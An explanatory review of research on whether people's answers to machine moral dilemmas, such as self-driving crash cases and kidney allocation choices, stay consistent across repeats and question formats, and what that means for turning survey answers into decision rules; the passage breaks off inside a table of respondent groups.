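# Inconsistency, indecision and instability in people's choices on machine moral dilemmas

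## What are people asked, and how do their answers become a rule for a machine?

A machine moral dilemma is a hypothetical case in which an automated system must decide who suffers a harm or who receives something scarce. In typical cases, a self-driving car must choose whom to spare when its brakes fail, or a system must choose which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Researchers have asked the public about such cases since the mid-2010s, and some have proposed building the answers into the machines. Asking people to judge or choose in order to infer what they value is called preference elicitation.

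The method appeals to engineers because there is no agreed list of ethical principles to write into software. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argued that a machine can do without such a list if it aggregates people's opinions on the dilemmas themselves. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, gave a more practical reason. Even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and didn't use the cars.

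Turning people's answers into a rule for a machine assumes that an answer reflects something lasting about the person who gives it. But many respondents answer the same dilemma differently on another day, give conflicting answers when the question takes a different form, or prefer not to choose when they are allowed to decline.

### A crash and a kidney

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues opened in June 2016. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die: a man, a woman and a boy. The user sees a drawing of each outcome, reads the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one of the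 drawings.

The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly
- men or women
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers
- staying on course or swerving

A session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of the first six dimensions in the list, and one is entirely random. The last three dimensions vary at random without being the focus of any dilemma. Across all users, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's, averaged over everything else that varied.

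The generator draws on about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users almost never see the same one twice, and the data cannot show whether they would repeat their answers. The interface also has only two buttons, so users who want the car to ignore the victims' age or status have no direct way to say so.

Kidney dilemmas are smaller and easier to repeat. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In one dilemma, Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese.

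The features differ from study to study. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) used only age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance that the patient's body rejects the organ. Because each patient is a short list of values, researchers can repeat a dilemma days later with the patients' positions on the screen swapped and the features reordered, so that participants are less likely to recognise it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave kidney dilemmas in this format to language models and compared the models' choices with people's.

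The crash and kidney questions are both pairwise comparisons, which show two options and ask which should be chosen. In the forms just described, they are also forced choices, meaning the respondent cannot decline to answer or rate the options as equal.

### From answers to weights

A survey can't include every case a machine will meet, so researchers fit a model of how each person chooses and use it to predict their choices in other cases. Most of these models come from random utility theory. As Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, each option has attributes, the person's valuation of the option is a sum over those attributes plus a random term, and the person picks the option with the highest total.

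The version that most kidney studies use is the Bradley–Terry model. For two patients A and B with n features, it reads:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + βₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ)

Here P(A) is the chance that the person chooses Patient A, A₁ is Patient A's value on the first feature (years of life gained, say), and β₁ is the weight of that feature. A weight measures how far one extra unit of the feature moves the choice. It is positive for a feature that counts in a patient's favour and negative for one that counts against, as past crimes usually do. A patient's priority score is the sum of their feature values, each multiplied by its weight, so the right-hand side of the formula is the difference between the two patients' scores. If d is that difference, the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most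 probable.

An imaginary respondent gives each year of life gained a weight of 0.1 and each dependent child a weight of 0.5, and these weights never change.

| Patient A | Patient B | Priority scores | Difference | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two separate answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, no children | 10 years, 2 children | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years, no children | 10 years, 1 child | 2.0 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
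| 20 years, 2 children | 10 years, no children | 3.0 and 1.0 | 2 | 88% | 21% |

The last column assumes that the respondent meets the dilemma twice and that the random term is drawn afresh each time. Even with fixed values, this person should change their answer about half the time on a close call and about one time in five on a fairly clear one. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the person's values have changed. Stronger evidence would be a shift in the weights, or reversals well above the rate that the weights predict.

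The random term may reflect real wavering in the person or considerations that the researcher failed to measure. In the second case, a respondent's choices could look random in the model even if they would answer an exact repeat the same way every time. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart with a survey that asks each question only once. They also cannot easily use such a survey to separate weak concern from erratic answering, because the model measures weights relative to the noise, so someone who answers haphazardly ends up with small weights on everything.

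### From weights to decisions

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the procedure to build a working algorithm. A kidney exchange lets patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. Several sets of trades may yield the same maximum number of transplants, and an ordinary algorithm picks among them arbitrarily. The team wanted to use public judgments to break those ties.

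Researchers first asked 100 people which patient characteristics a policy ought to consider, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Giving each characteristic two values produced eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then had to choose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. The researchers fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. It can be written as P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where each p is the exponential of a profile's priority score. The top profile, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, had a p of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission had a p of 0.236, so the model gives the healthy patient a 1 / 1.236, or 81%, chance of being chosen over the other. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission came last, with a p of about 0.003.

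The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the profiles. Among the sets of trades that achieve that number, it then looks for the one with the highest total weight. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because their respondents had never compared different numbers of patients, such as two of one profile against three of another. In simulations, the standard algorithm matched about 62% of pairs whatever the profile, while the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Replacing the weights with almost equal numbers in the same order made very little difference, so modest errors in the weights should do little harm in this use unless they reorder the profiles. The team presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend its weights for a real exchange.

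Noothigattu and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, with 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people. They first fitted a separate model for each person, using the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry in which the random term follows a bell curve. In principle, each new dilemma could be decided by a vote across all the individual models, but this would take too long when a car is about to crash. The team therefore averaged everyone's weights in advance into a single summary model, and the car would choose the option with the highest average score. They proved that, given the summary model, this option would be a winner under all the standard voting rules. On test dilemmas with two options, the summary model's choice matched the result of an estimated vote across the individual models 98.2% of the time.

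That figure tests the averaging step, not whether each person's model was right to begin with. Each model has weights for 23 features, estimated from only about 14 answers. The team acknowledged that this may be too few answers, and that hurried or poorly informed users may answer inconsistently, but believed that much of this noise cancels out in the aggregate. Averaging does remove errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most respondents share, such as a common reaction to how a question is asked.

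In the United States, a recently adopted policy already uses a weighted sum of this kind to rank candidates for donor lungs, and officials are considering the same for hearts. The weights come from stakeholders' comparisons of patient attributes. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object that these comparisons confuse means with ends. They would rather ask people to compare the results of a whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness of access, and let a computer work out which patients to prioritise. Their method also relies on pairwise comparisons, so it still needs answers that people would stand by.

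### Changed answers, order effects, contradictions and indecision

People's answers can trouble these models in four ways, which are easy to run together.

The clearest form of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question. For example, a respondent might give a kidney to Patient A on Monday and to Patient B on Thursday, although nothing about the patients has changed. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, respondents changed their answers roughly 10–18% of the time on controversial dilemmas.

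An order effect is a change in answers caused by a question's position or by what came before it. For example, someone might spare the passengers when a crash dilemma opens the survey, but spare the pedestrians when the same dilemma follows three crashes in which pedestrians died. This change has an identifiable cause, and if many people react the same way, it will also shift the average answer.

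A respondent might prefer Patient A when comparing two patients side by side, but give Patient B the higher rating when rating each alone. This contradiction between question forms violates procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. It can occur even if the respondent would give the same two answers every time.

Indecision means declining to favour either option. A respondent who is allowed to flip a coin between the two patients, and does so, is undecided in this sense, and might choose the coin every time. A forced-choice question hides this indecision because the same respondent has to pick a patient, may pick arbitrarily, and so may look like someone who keeps changing their mind.

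All four concern a single person, whereas people can disagree with one another even when each of them answers consistently. In the dilemma of the underweight and the obese patient, answers split 53% to 47%, yet the average participant gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time. The split would have looked much the same if everyone had answered at random. Researchers therefore cannot tell a divided public from an undecided one by pooling answers from one sitting, although the two might call for very different rules.

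### What the usual method assumes

Most projects survey each person once. Keswani and colleagues call this the standard approach and point out that it treats moral preferences as fixed. Psychologists who design questionnaires routinely report whether people give similar answers on two occasions, but Boerstler and colleagues complain that most preference surveys in AI do not check this.

The usual method also assumes that everyone has a strict preference, or at least that people hesitate only between options of nearly equal value. McElfresh and colleagues use an invented vote to show how this assumption can change the outcome. Sixteen stakeholders must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 votes to 6. When the same people may also answer "undecided", 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 are undecided. Counting each undecided answer as half a vote for each option makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5.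 The right result depends on what the seven people meant by "undecided".

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that the Bradley–Terry model reduces indecision to noise between two decisive answers. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill either the respondent's mother or a thousand strangers, and the respondent may be torn because both claims are very strong. The same person is indifferent when choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. If the two options' scores are close in both cases, the model treats the cases identically and predicts a probability near 50% for each option.

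Finally, the method assumes that the form of the question does not matter. McElfresh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the order of questions and the set of options affect the preferences people express. Smeele and colleagues doubt that a weighted sum can represent moral decisions, since people often make them using rules of thumb, emotions and convictions about rights. Some convictions also cannot be expressed in a single comparison. Flanigan and Si give the example of a person who wants the car's rule, taken as a whole, not to harm a protected group disproportionately. Whom that person would spare in one crash depends on whom the car spares in all the others.

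## How often do people change their answer to the same dilemma?

Researchers must give people the same dilemma more than once to measure how often they change their answers. Two teams have done this with kidney dilemmas, and psychologists have done it with older thought experiments in which killing one person saves several others.

### Ten sessions of kidney dilemmas

Boerstler and colleagues ran the most intensive retest. They asked participants from Prolific, an online survey panel, to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 dilemmas in each. Most dilemmas paired patients with randomly chosen features. Two were attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by having the transplant. Six dilemmas came back in every session in reshuffled form. Study One described patients by four features and showed each repeated dilemma once per session. Study Two used five features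 and showed each repeated dilemma twice per session, so someone who completed it faced each of the six 20 times.

The team meant three of the six dilemmas to be easy and three to divide people. In one easy dilemma from Study Two, both patients have waited 5 years. Patient A would gain 20 years of life, has one elderly dependent, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight. Patient B would gain 10 years, has no elderly dependents, could not work and is morbidly obese. Patient A was favoured in 99.7% of answers. In one dilemma meant to divide people, Patient A would gain 25 years, has two elderly dependents, has waited 5 years, could work only 10 hours and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited 7 years, could work 30 hours and is overweight. Patient A was favoured in 63% of answers.

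For each person and each repeated dilemma, the team calculated response stability, the share of repeats on which a person gives their own most frequent answer:

response stability = (times the person chose their most frequent answer) / (times the person saw the dilemma)

A participant who picks the same patient on 8 of 10 occasions has a response stability of 80%, whether the patient is A or B. With two options, the lowest possible value is 50%.

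The analysis covers only people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which was 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two. In Study Two, average response stability was 99.0–99.6% on the three easy dilemmas and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three contested ones. In Study One, two of the dilemmas that the team had expected to divide people did not. About 92% of answers to each favoured the same patient, and response stability was 94–95%. On the one that did divide people, 59% to 41%, stability was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues put instability on contested dilemmas at 10–18%, but their results for the individual dilemmas range from 10% to 14%.

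Individual scores varied widely, ranging from 50% to 100% on the contested dilemmas of Study Two. On each of these dilemmas, roughly 15 to 23 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time, but only 5 did so on all six repeated dilemmas.

Accidental clicks can explain little of this inconsistency. After each choice in Study Two, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated dilemma.

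### A larger group and more features

The first results came from so few participants that they might not apply to other people. Keswani and colleagues followed up with a similar but much larger study that used eight features per patient. They planned five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results describe only these 404. Each repeated dilemma appeared twice per session, so most of the 404 answered it between 6 and 10 times.

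The six repeated dilemmas differ in how evenly the features are split between the patients. In two, one feature favours one patient and the remaining seven favour the other. For example, Patient A would gain 15 years of life and Patient B only 10, but Patient B has two dependents to Patient A's none, has waited six years longer, has no violent crimes to Patient A's two, and does better on the other four features. In another two dilemmas, two features favour each patient and the rest are equal. In the last two, four features favour each patient.

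Instability, meaning 100% minus response stability, averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the dilemma. It was lower on the two lopsided dilemmas than on the other four, and the differences between dilemmas were far larger than chance would produce. Instability on the contested dilemmas in the earlier study was in the middle of this range.

Neither study shows how often people change their answers to kidney dilemmas in general, because the researchers chose which dilemmas to repeat. Keswani and colleagues picked their six from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, partly because agreement between respondents varied widely across the six. Answers would change more often in a survey with more close calls, and almost never in one with mostly obvious choices.

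### What the percentages mean

Someone with a response stability of 86% gives their usual answer to a dilemma 86% of the time, so a survey that includes the dilemma once has a 14% chance of recording their less usual answer.

Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time and the other answer 14% of the time has a more than 14% chance of answering differently in two surveys, because the other answer could come first or second. If the two occasions are independent, the chance is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

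| Response stability | Chance that one answer departs from the usual one | Chance that two answers differ | Where an average of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2% | Easy dilemmas in Boerstler and colleagues |
| 94% | 6% | 11% | Steadiest dilemma in Keswani and colleagues |
| 86% | 14% | 24% | Contested dilemmas in Boerstler and colleagues |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | Least steady dilemma in Keswani and colleagues |
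| 50% | 50% | 50% | Nowhere: a person with no usual answer |

The third column is exact for one person but somewhat too high for a group with the same average, because some members never change their answer. For the dilemma of the underweight and the obese patient, accounting for the spread of individual scores that Boerstler and colleagues report lowers the figure from 24% to about 20%. Two answers to this dilemma from different people would differ about half the time.

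The 50% minimum is also a misleading benchmark for random answering, because one side of a coin usually comes out ahead by chance. The leading side gets an average of 59% of the tosses in a series of 20, and 66% in a series of 6. Short series of repeats therefore make people look steadier than they are. On the least steady dilemma in the larger study, the average of 80% is less than halfway from random answering to always giving the same answer.

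Response stability also doesn't depend on the order of a participant's answers. Someone who chooses Patient A for one week and Patient B for the next scores 50%, and so does someone who alternates daily, but the first looks much more like a person who has changed their mind.

### Trolley-type dilemmas

Before the kidney studies, most of the evidence came from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to cause one death to prevent several. The best known is the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave people six of these dilemmas, then the same six again 6–8 days later. Of the 461 people they recruited from the United States and the United Kingdom, 288 returned and passed the attention checks in both rounds.

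Participants rated each action from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". A reversal is a change from one side of 4 to the other, which is the nearest equivalent to choosing a different patient.

| Dilemma | The sacrifice | Correlation between rounds | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
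| Shark | Luring a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | Cutting a fellow hostage's throat so that the rest can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Killing a surgical patient to give the organs to five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |

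On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale between rounds, and those who did moved by 3.6 points. Few of them went only from a slight yes to a slight no. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, so about a quarter took a side in one round that they did not take in the other.

The 8–20% in the last column is the share of people in the trolley study whose answers on two occasions were opposed, whereas the 10–14% for contested kidney dilemmas is the share of answers that depart from a person's usual one. The kidney figure comparable to the trolley range is the one in five calculated above, which is at the top of that range. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since an undecided person could choose "Neither" in the trolley study but had to pick a patient in the kidney studies.

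Across the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed their answer, 33% reversed once, 16% twice and about 5% more often. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the instability comes mainly from many people changing a few answers, rather than from a few erratic respondents. If researchers used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian, meaning willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good, about one person in seven would get a different label a week later.

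When 241 of the participants returned for a third round after another week, 12% reversed between the second and third rounds, slightly fewer than before.

The correlations in the table are test-retest reliabilities, which measure how closely the same people's answers on two occasions correspond. They averaged 0.66. If each rating combines a lasting opinion with new random noise each time, this means about a third of the variation between people's ratings on any one day is noise.

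A correlation can mislead as a measure of how often individuals change their answers, because it also depends on how much people differ from one another. The transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation, probably because most people reject killing the patient. Their ratings are therefore close together, and even small changes weaken the correlation.

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had earlier obtained the same figure of 0.66 by asking 122 adults for yes-or-no judgments on sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. They took this as evidence that people's judgments are highly consistent, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong regard their own result as a replication. The two figures are not quite comparable, however, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas.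 Averaging cancels out some of the changes in answers to individual dilemmas, so a person's overall willingness to sacrifice can be fairly steady even if their answer to any one dilemma is not.

### Other moral and medical questions

Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be hard, so people might waver more on them than on ordinary moral questions. Rehren (2020) expected this in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis based on the same dilemma ratings. The thesis compares the dilemmas with two questionnaires in which people rate their agreement with general statements, such as that it is acceptable to steal food if you are starving. The questionnaires group their statements by theme, such as harm, loyalty or property, and the ranges below run from the least to the most stable theme.

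| What people judged | Interval | Correlation between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Six sacrificial dilemmas | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 123 students | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 137 adults | 1 month | 0.46–0.75 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 127 panel members | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, 137 adults | 1 month | 0.66–0.87 |

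Psychologists conventionally treat 0.70 as adequate, and most of these ranges straddle it. Rehren concludes that dilemmas are not unusually unstable. At first sight, reversal rates support this conclusion. The panel members crossed the midpoint on 13–20% of statements over two and a half years, depending on the theme, compared with 14% for the dilemmas.

But the dilemmas were repeated after a week, and the statements after two and a half years. If people drifted steadily away from their earlier views, the dilemmas should have produced far fewer reversals. Either answers to the dilemmas are less stable, or most changes of answer appear within days and become only a little more common afterwards. The panel data tend to support the second explanation, since reversals were only a little less common over a one-year interval, at 10–15%.

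Health researchers also repeat questions, though usually about people's own care. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer both times when asked whether they would take a cancer test. Nearly everyone wanted the test, which makes the question similar to an easy kidney dilemma. People were less consistent about how much the test was worth to them. Of the 42 who gave a valid amount both times, only 14 gave the same amount.

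*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports the same contrast. Researchers in Lebanon interviewed 21 people again after three to four weeks. All 21 ranked the same health state as best, but six changed their minds about which of two very bad states was the worst.

People answer some repeated questions with little consistency. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports an experiment in which respondents chose between two packages of care or declined both. When respondents faced one of these choices again, only 57.9% of answers matched the original. Picking one of the two packages at random each time would have produced about 50% agreement.

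### Limits of the retests

Every study lost many of its participants. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 63% of their recruits, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong 62%, and Keswani and colleagues 29%. People who keep returning and pass the attention checks are probably more careful than those who drop out, so ordinary survey respondents may waver more than the figures suggest. On the other hand, few surveys ask for 600 near-identical judgments, and boredom may have made even careful people erratic.

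The participants were also lay people from online panels who decided about fictional patients. Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often, and for different reasons. People deciding about a real patient might think harder and change their answers less, or find the choice more painful and change them more. None of these studies can show which.

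Participants who recognise a dilemma may also repeat their earlier answer from memory, which would make their judgment look steadier than it is. The kidney studies guarded against this fairly well by reshuffling each repeated dilemma and surrounding it with dozens of similar ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names, but a story about cutting a hostage's throat is easy to remember after a week.

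Answering again may also change what people think. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged pairs of morally equivalent cases. One group answered the same cases a second time, one by one, and the mismatch between their answers to equivalent cases fell by 23% on average. Later answers in a long series may therefore reflect views that the earlier questions have already made more consistent.

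The kidney and trolley retests cover days or weeks, but an allocation policy might stay in force for years. Hannikainen (2018) had a panel judge several sacrificial dilemmas again after eight years and found no overall change. That result is for the group as a whole, which would also show no change if equal numbers of people switched in each direction.

*Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a survey on how the public values health gains in different age groups, argues that decision-makers should care less about individual consistency than about whether a repeat of the study would give the same overall result. A large survey usually would, as long as people waver independently of one another, but a close result in a small survey could reverse. If the 52 participants in Study Two answered the dilemma of the underweight and the obese patient once more, their wavering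 alone would typically shift the 53-to-47 split by about four percentage points, and the other patient would win the majority roughly one time in four. With 2,000 respondents who wavered to the same degree, the typical shift would be less than one point. Averaging across people does not help a decision aid that is meant to follow one doctor's judgment.

None of these retests used self-driving car dilemmas, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that such dilemmas might give very different results. Sacrificial dilemmas are the closest substitute because they also trade lives against lives. But in sacrificial dilemmas people decide whether someone should act or stand by, while in many crash dilemmas they decide which of two groups a car should hit. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain research suggesting that people judge a choice between two actions differently from a choice between acting and not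 acting. The 8–20% reversal rates are therefore only a rough guide to how often people would change their minds about a crash.

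## Why do the answers change?

Someone who picks a different patient when a dilemma is repeated may have clicked carelessly, had too many details to keep track of, found the options almost equal, switched to a different rule, or reached a new view after more thought. These explanations make different predictions about how long people take, which dilemmas they waver on and whether the new answer lasts. Researchers have checked several of these predictions against the retest data, but some of the checks are weaker than they look.

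### Haste and inattention

Boerstler and colleagues found that on contested dilemmas, unstable answers took longer than stable ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1, which suggests that people weren't changing their answers because they were rushing. Inattention also seems an unlikely explanation. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues excluded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, and average instability still reached 20% on one dilemma.

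The larger study also links slow answers to unstable ones, though less strongly. The team rescaled each participant's response times from 0 (their fastest answer) to 1 (their slowest). In a regression that also accounts for difficulty and the number of features a person uses, response stability is about 8 percentage points lower at 1 than at 0.

Crash dilemmas show a similar pattern in timing, although the data contain no repeated questions. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) analysed 22,451 Moral Machine answers from 1,727 respondents in the United States. It modelled each respondent's values and estimated the chance that they would make the car swerve in each dilemma. Respondents took longest over the dilemmas where this estimate was least certain, meaning closest to 50%.

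People seem to hesitate over the answers they later change, but a slow answer could also come from someone who looked away from the screen. Keswani and colleagues dropped answers that took unusually long, which excludes those delayed by long breaks but not those delayed by brief distractions.

### Close calls

People would be expected to hesitate over close calls, but a call that is close for one person can be obvious to another. Researchers therefore estimate the difficulty of a dilemma separately for each respondent, from the gap between the two patients' priority scores under weights fitted to that respondent's own answers. Keswani and colleagues define difficulty as

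difficulty(A, B) = −| β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + βₙ(Aₙ − Bₙ) |

A difficulty of 0 means the options are evenly matched, and the number becomes more negative as the choice becomes clearer. The team fitted the weights only to dilemmas that did not repeat, so a person's wavering on a repeated dilemma could not affect the estimate of its difficulty.

In one of their repeated dilemmas, the patients match on four features, including years of life gained. Patient A is obese and has no dependents, violent crimes or drinking habit. Patient B has a normal weight, three dependents, two violent crimes and one drink a day. The table shows the scores for three imaginary respondents who care only about dependents and crimes.

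| Weight per dependent | Weight per crime | A's score | B's score | Size of difference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either patient, 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Patient B, 75% |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 | Patient A, 92% |

Boerstler and colleagues found that people gave steadier answers when the difference between their scores was larger. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.54. In the larger study, each extra unit of difference raised response stability by about 4 percentage points.

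This is the best-supported explanation, but the correlation probably overstates the effect. Haphazard answering shrinks all of a person's fitted weights, so a careless person appears to find every dilemma a close call. Comparing the same people across dilemmas avoids this problem and still supports the explanation. Participants in the larger study were steadier on the two lopsided dilemmas than on the other four. Respondents also disagreed with one another most on the dilemmas where individuals wavered most.

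Keswani and colleagues argue that instability isn't just random noise, because it is associated with difficulty, complex decision-making and longer deliberation. The link with difficulty doesn't support that conclusion, because people who gave each factor a fixed weight, with some random noise, would also change their answers more often on difficult dilemmas.

The regression suggests that the fitted scores miss something. It implies a stability of about 76% on a predicted tie for a person who relies equally on four features and answers at a middling pace. Tossing a coin would give 62–66% over the 6 to 10 repeats most participants saw. Many predicted ties are therefore probably not ties to the person choosing, either because the weights contain errors or because a weighted sum leaves out something the person cares about.

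### The number of features

People may change their answers because eight features for each of two patients are too many to keep in mind. Instability rates on contested dilemmas with four or five features fall within the range found with eight, but comparing the two kidney studies can't settle the question because they also used different dilemmas and survey panels. Neither study gave the same people equally close choices with few features and with many.

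In the larger study, conflict between the features seems to affect how steadily people answer more than the number of features on which the patients differ. Answers were steadiest in the two lopsided dilemmas, where the patients differ on all eight features. People wavered more in the dilemmas where the patients differ on only four features, two favouring each patient.

Economists have found much the same outside ethics. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) studied choices between options with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. They assume that a comparison is difficult when it involves pronounced tradeoffs. Their model explains a large share of the variation between problems in how inconsistently people choose.

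Two options can be close in value without involving a pronounced tradeoff. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and are identical except that one would gain an extra year of life, and a respondent gives each year a weight of 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the respondent will choose that patient only 52% of the time. It makes the same prediction for two very different patients whose large advantages almost cancel out. Most people would surely give the kidney to the patient with the extra year every time, and would waver only between the very different patients.

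The number of features on the screen may also matter less than the number a person uses. Keswani and colleagues estimated the second number with a measure called model entropy. They fitted a model to each person's answers in one session and calculated s, each feature's share of the total influence on the model's predictions. The entropy is then

model entropy = −( s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₈ ln s₈ )

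Entropy is 0 for someone who decides on a single feature, 0.69 for someone who relies equally on two, and 2.08 for someone who relies equally on all eight. People with higher entropy had less stable answers. According to the regression, doubling the number of equally important features lowers response stability by about 8 percentage points.

But cause and effect could run the other way. If a respondent cares only about years of life gained but often clicks on the wrong patient, some of the wrong clicks will happen to favour patients with more dependents or fewer crimes. The fitted model will then give those features some influence, and the entropy will rise. The study also counted the features each person used, meaning those with more than 10% of the total influence. With eight features the average share is 12.5%, so someone answering at random could easily appear to use many of them.

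Asking people which features they use doesn't settle whether extra features cause wavering. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models among people with the steadiest answers, who relied on few features but reported that more were important. To test whether extra features have this effect, researchers would have to vary the number of features while keeping the choices equally close.

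### A change in the person's rule

The rule behind a person's answers might stay the same even if each answer is noisy. Researchers cannot observe this rule directly, so they fit a separate model to the person's answers from each session. Model stability measures how much these models' predictions agree, corrected for chance.

Boerstler and colleagues used the models from each session to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person gave the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. The predictions could differ even if the person had not changed their mind, because a model fitted to 60 answers is only an estimate and depends on which dilemmas came up that day. The team therefore simulated a person who follows one rule perfectly, and fitted models to that person's answers in the same way. Those models gave the same prediction for only about 88% of pairs.

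About 12 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement would appear even if nobody ever wavered. The remaining 8 points come from the participants, but not necessarily because they changed their rule. A real person with fixed values might make several noisy choices in a session, each shifting the fitted weights slightly, whereas the simulated person makes none. A fairer baseline for detecting a change of rule would be a simulated person with fixed weights who wavers as often as the participants did.

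Keswani and colleagues calculated model stability on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The score is 1 when the models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

The team also compared model stability with the time between sessions. This is a better test for a change of rule, because pure noise should produce as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions a week apart. Model stability fell as the gap grew, which suggests that some people's rules drifted, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.12). The longest gaps always involve a person's earliest sessions. If people were still getting used to the task in those sessions, models from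 sessions far apart would differ more even without continuing drift.

### Four groups of respondents

An average can hide differences between people, so Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median for response stability and for model stability. They then looked at how each group's fitted models changed from session to session, and proposed three mechanisms.

| Answers | Models | People | Model entropy | Proposed mechanism |
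|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Starts low and falls | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Starts higher and falls | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Stays fairly high | A constant but complex rule |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Stays highest | Shifting weights |

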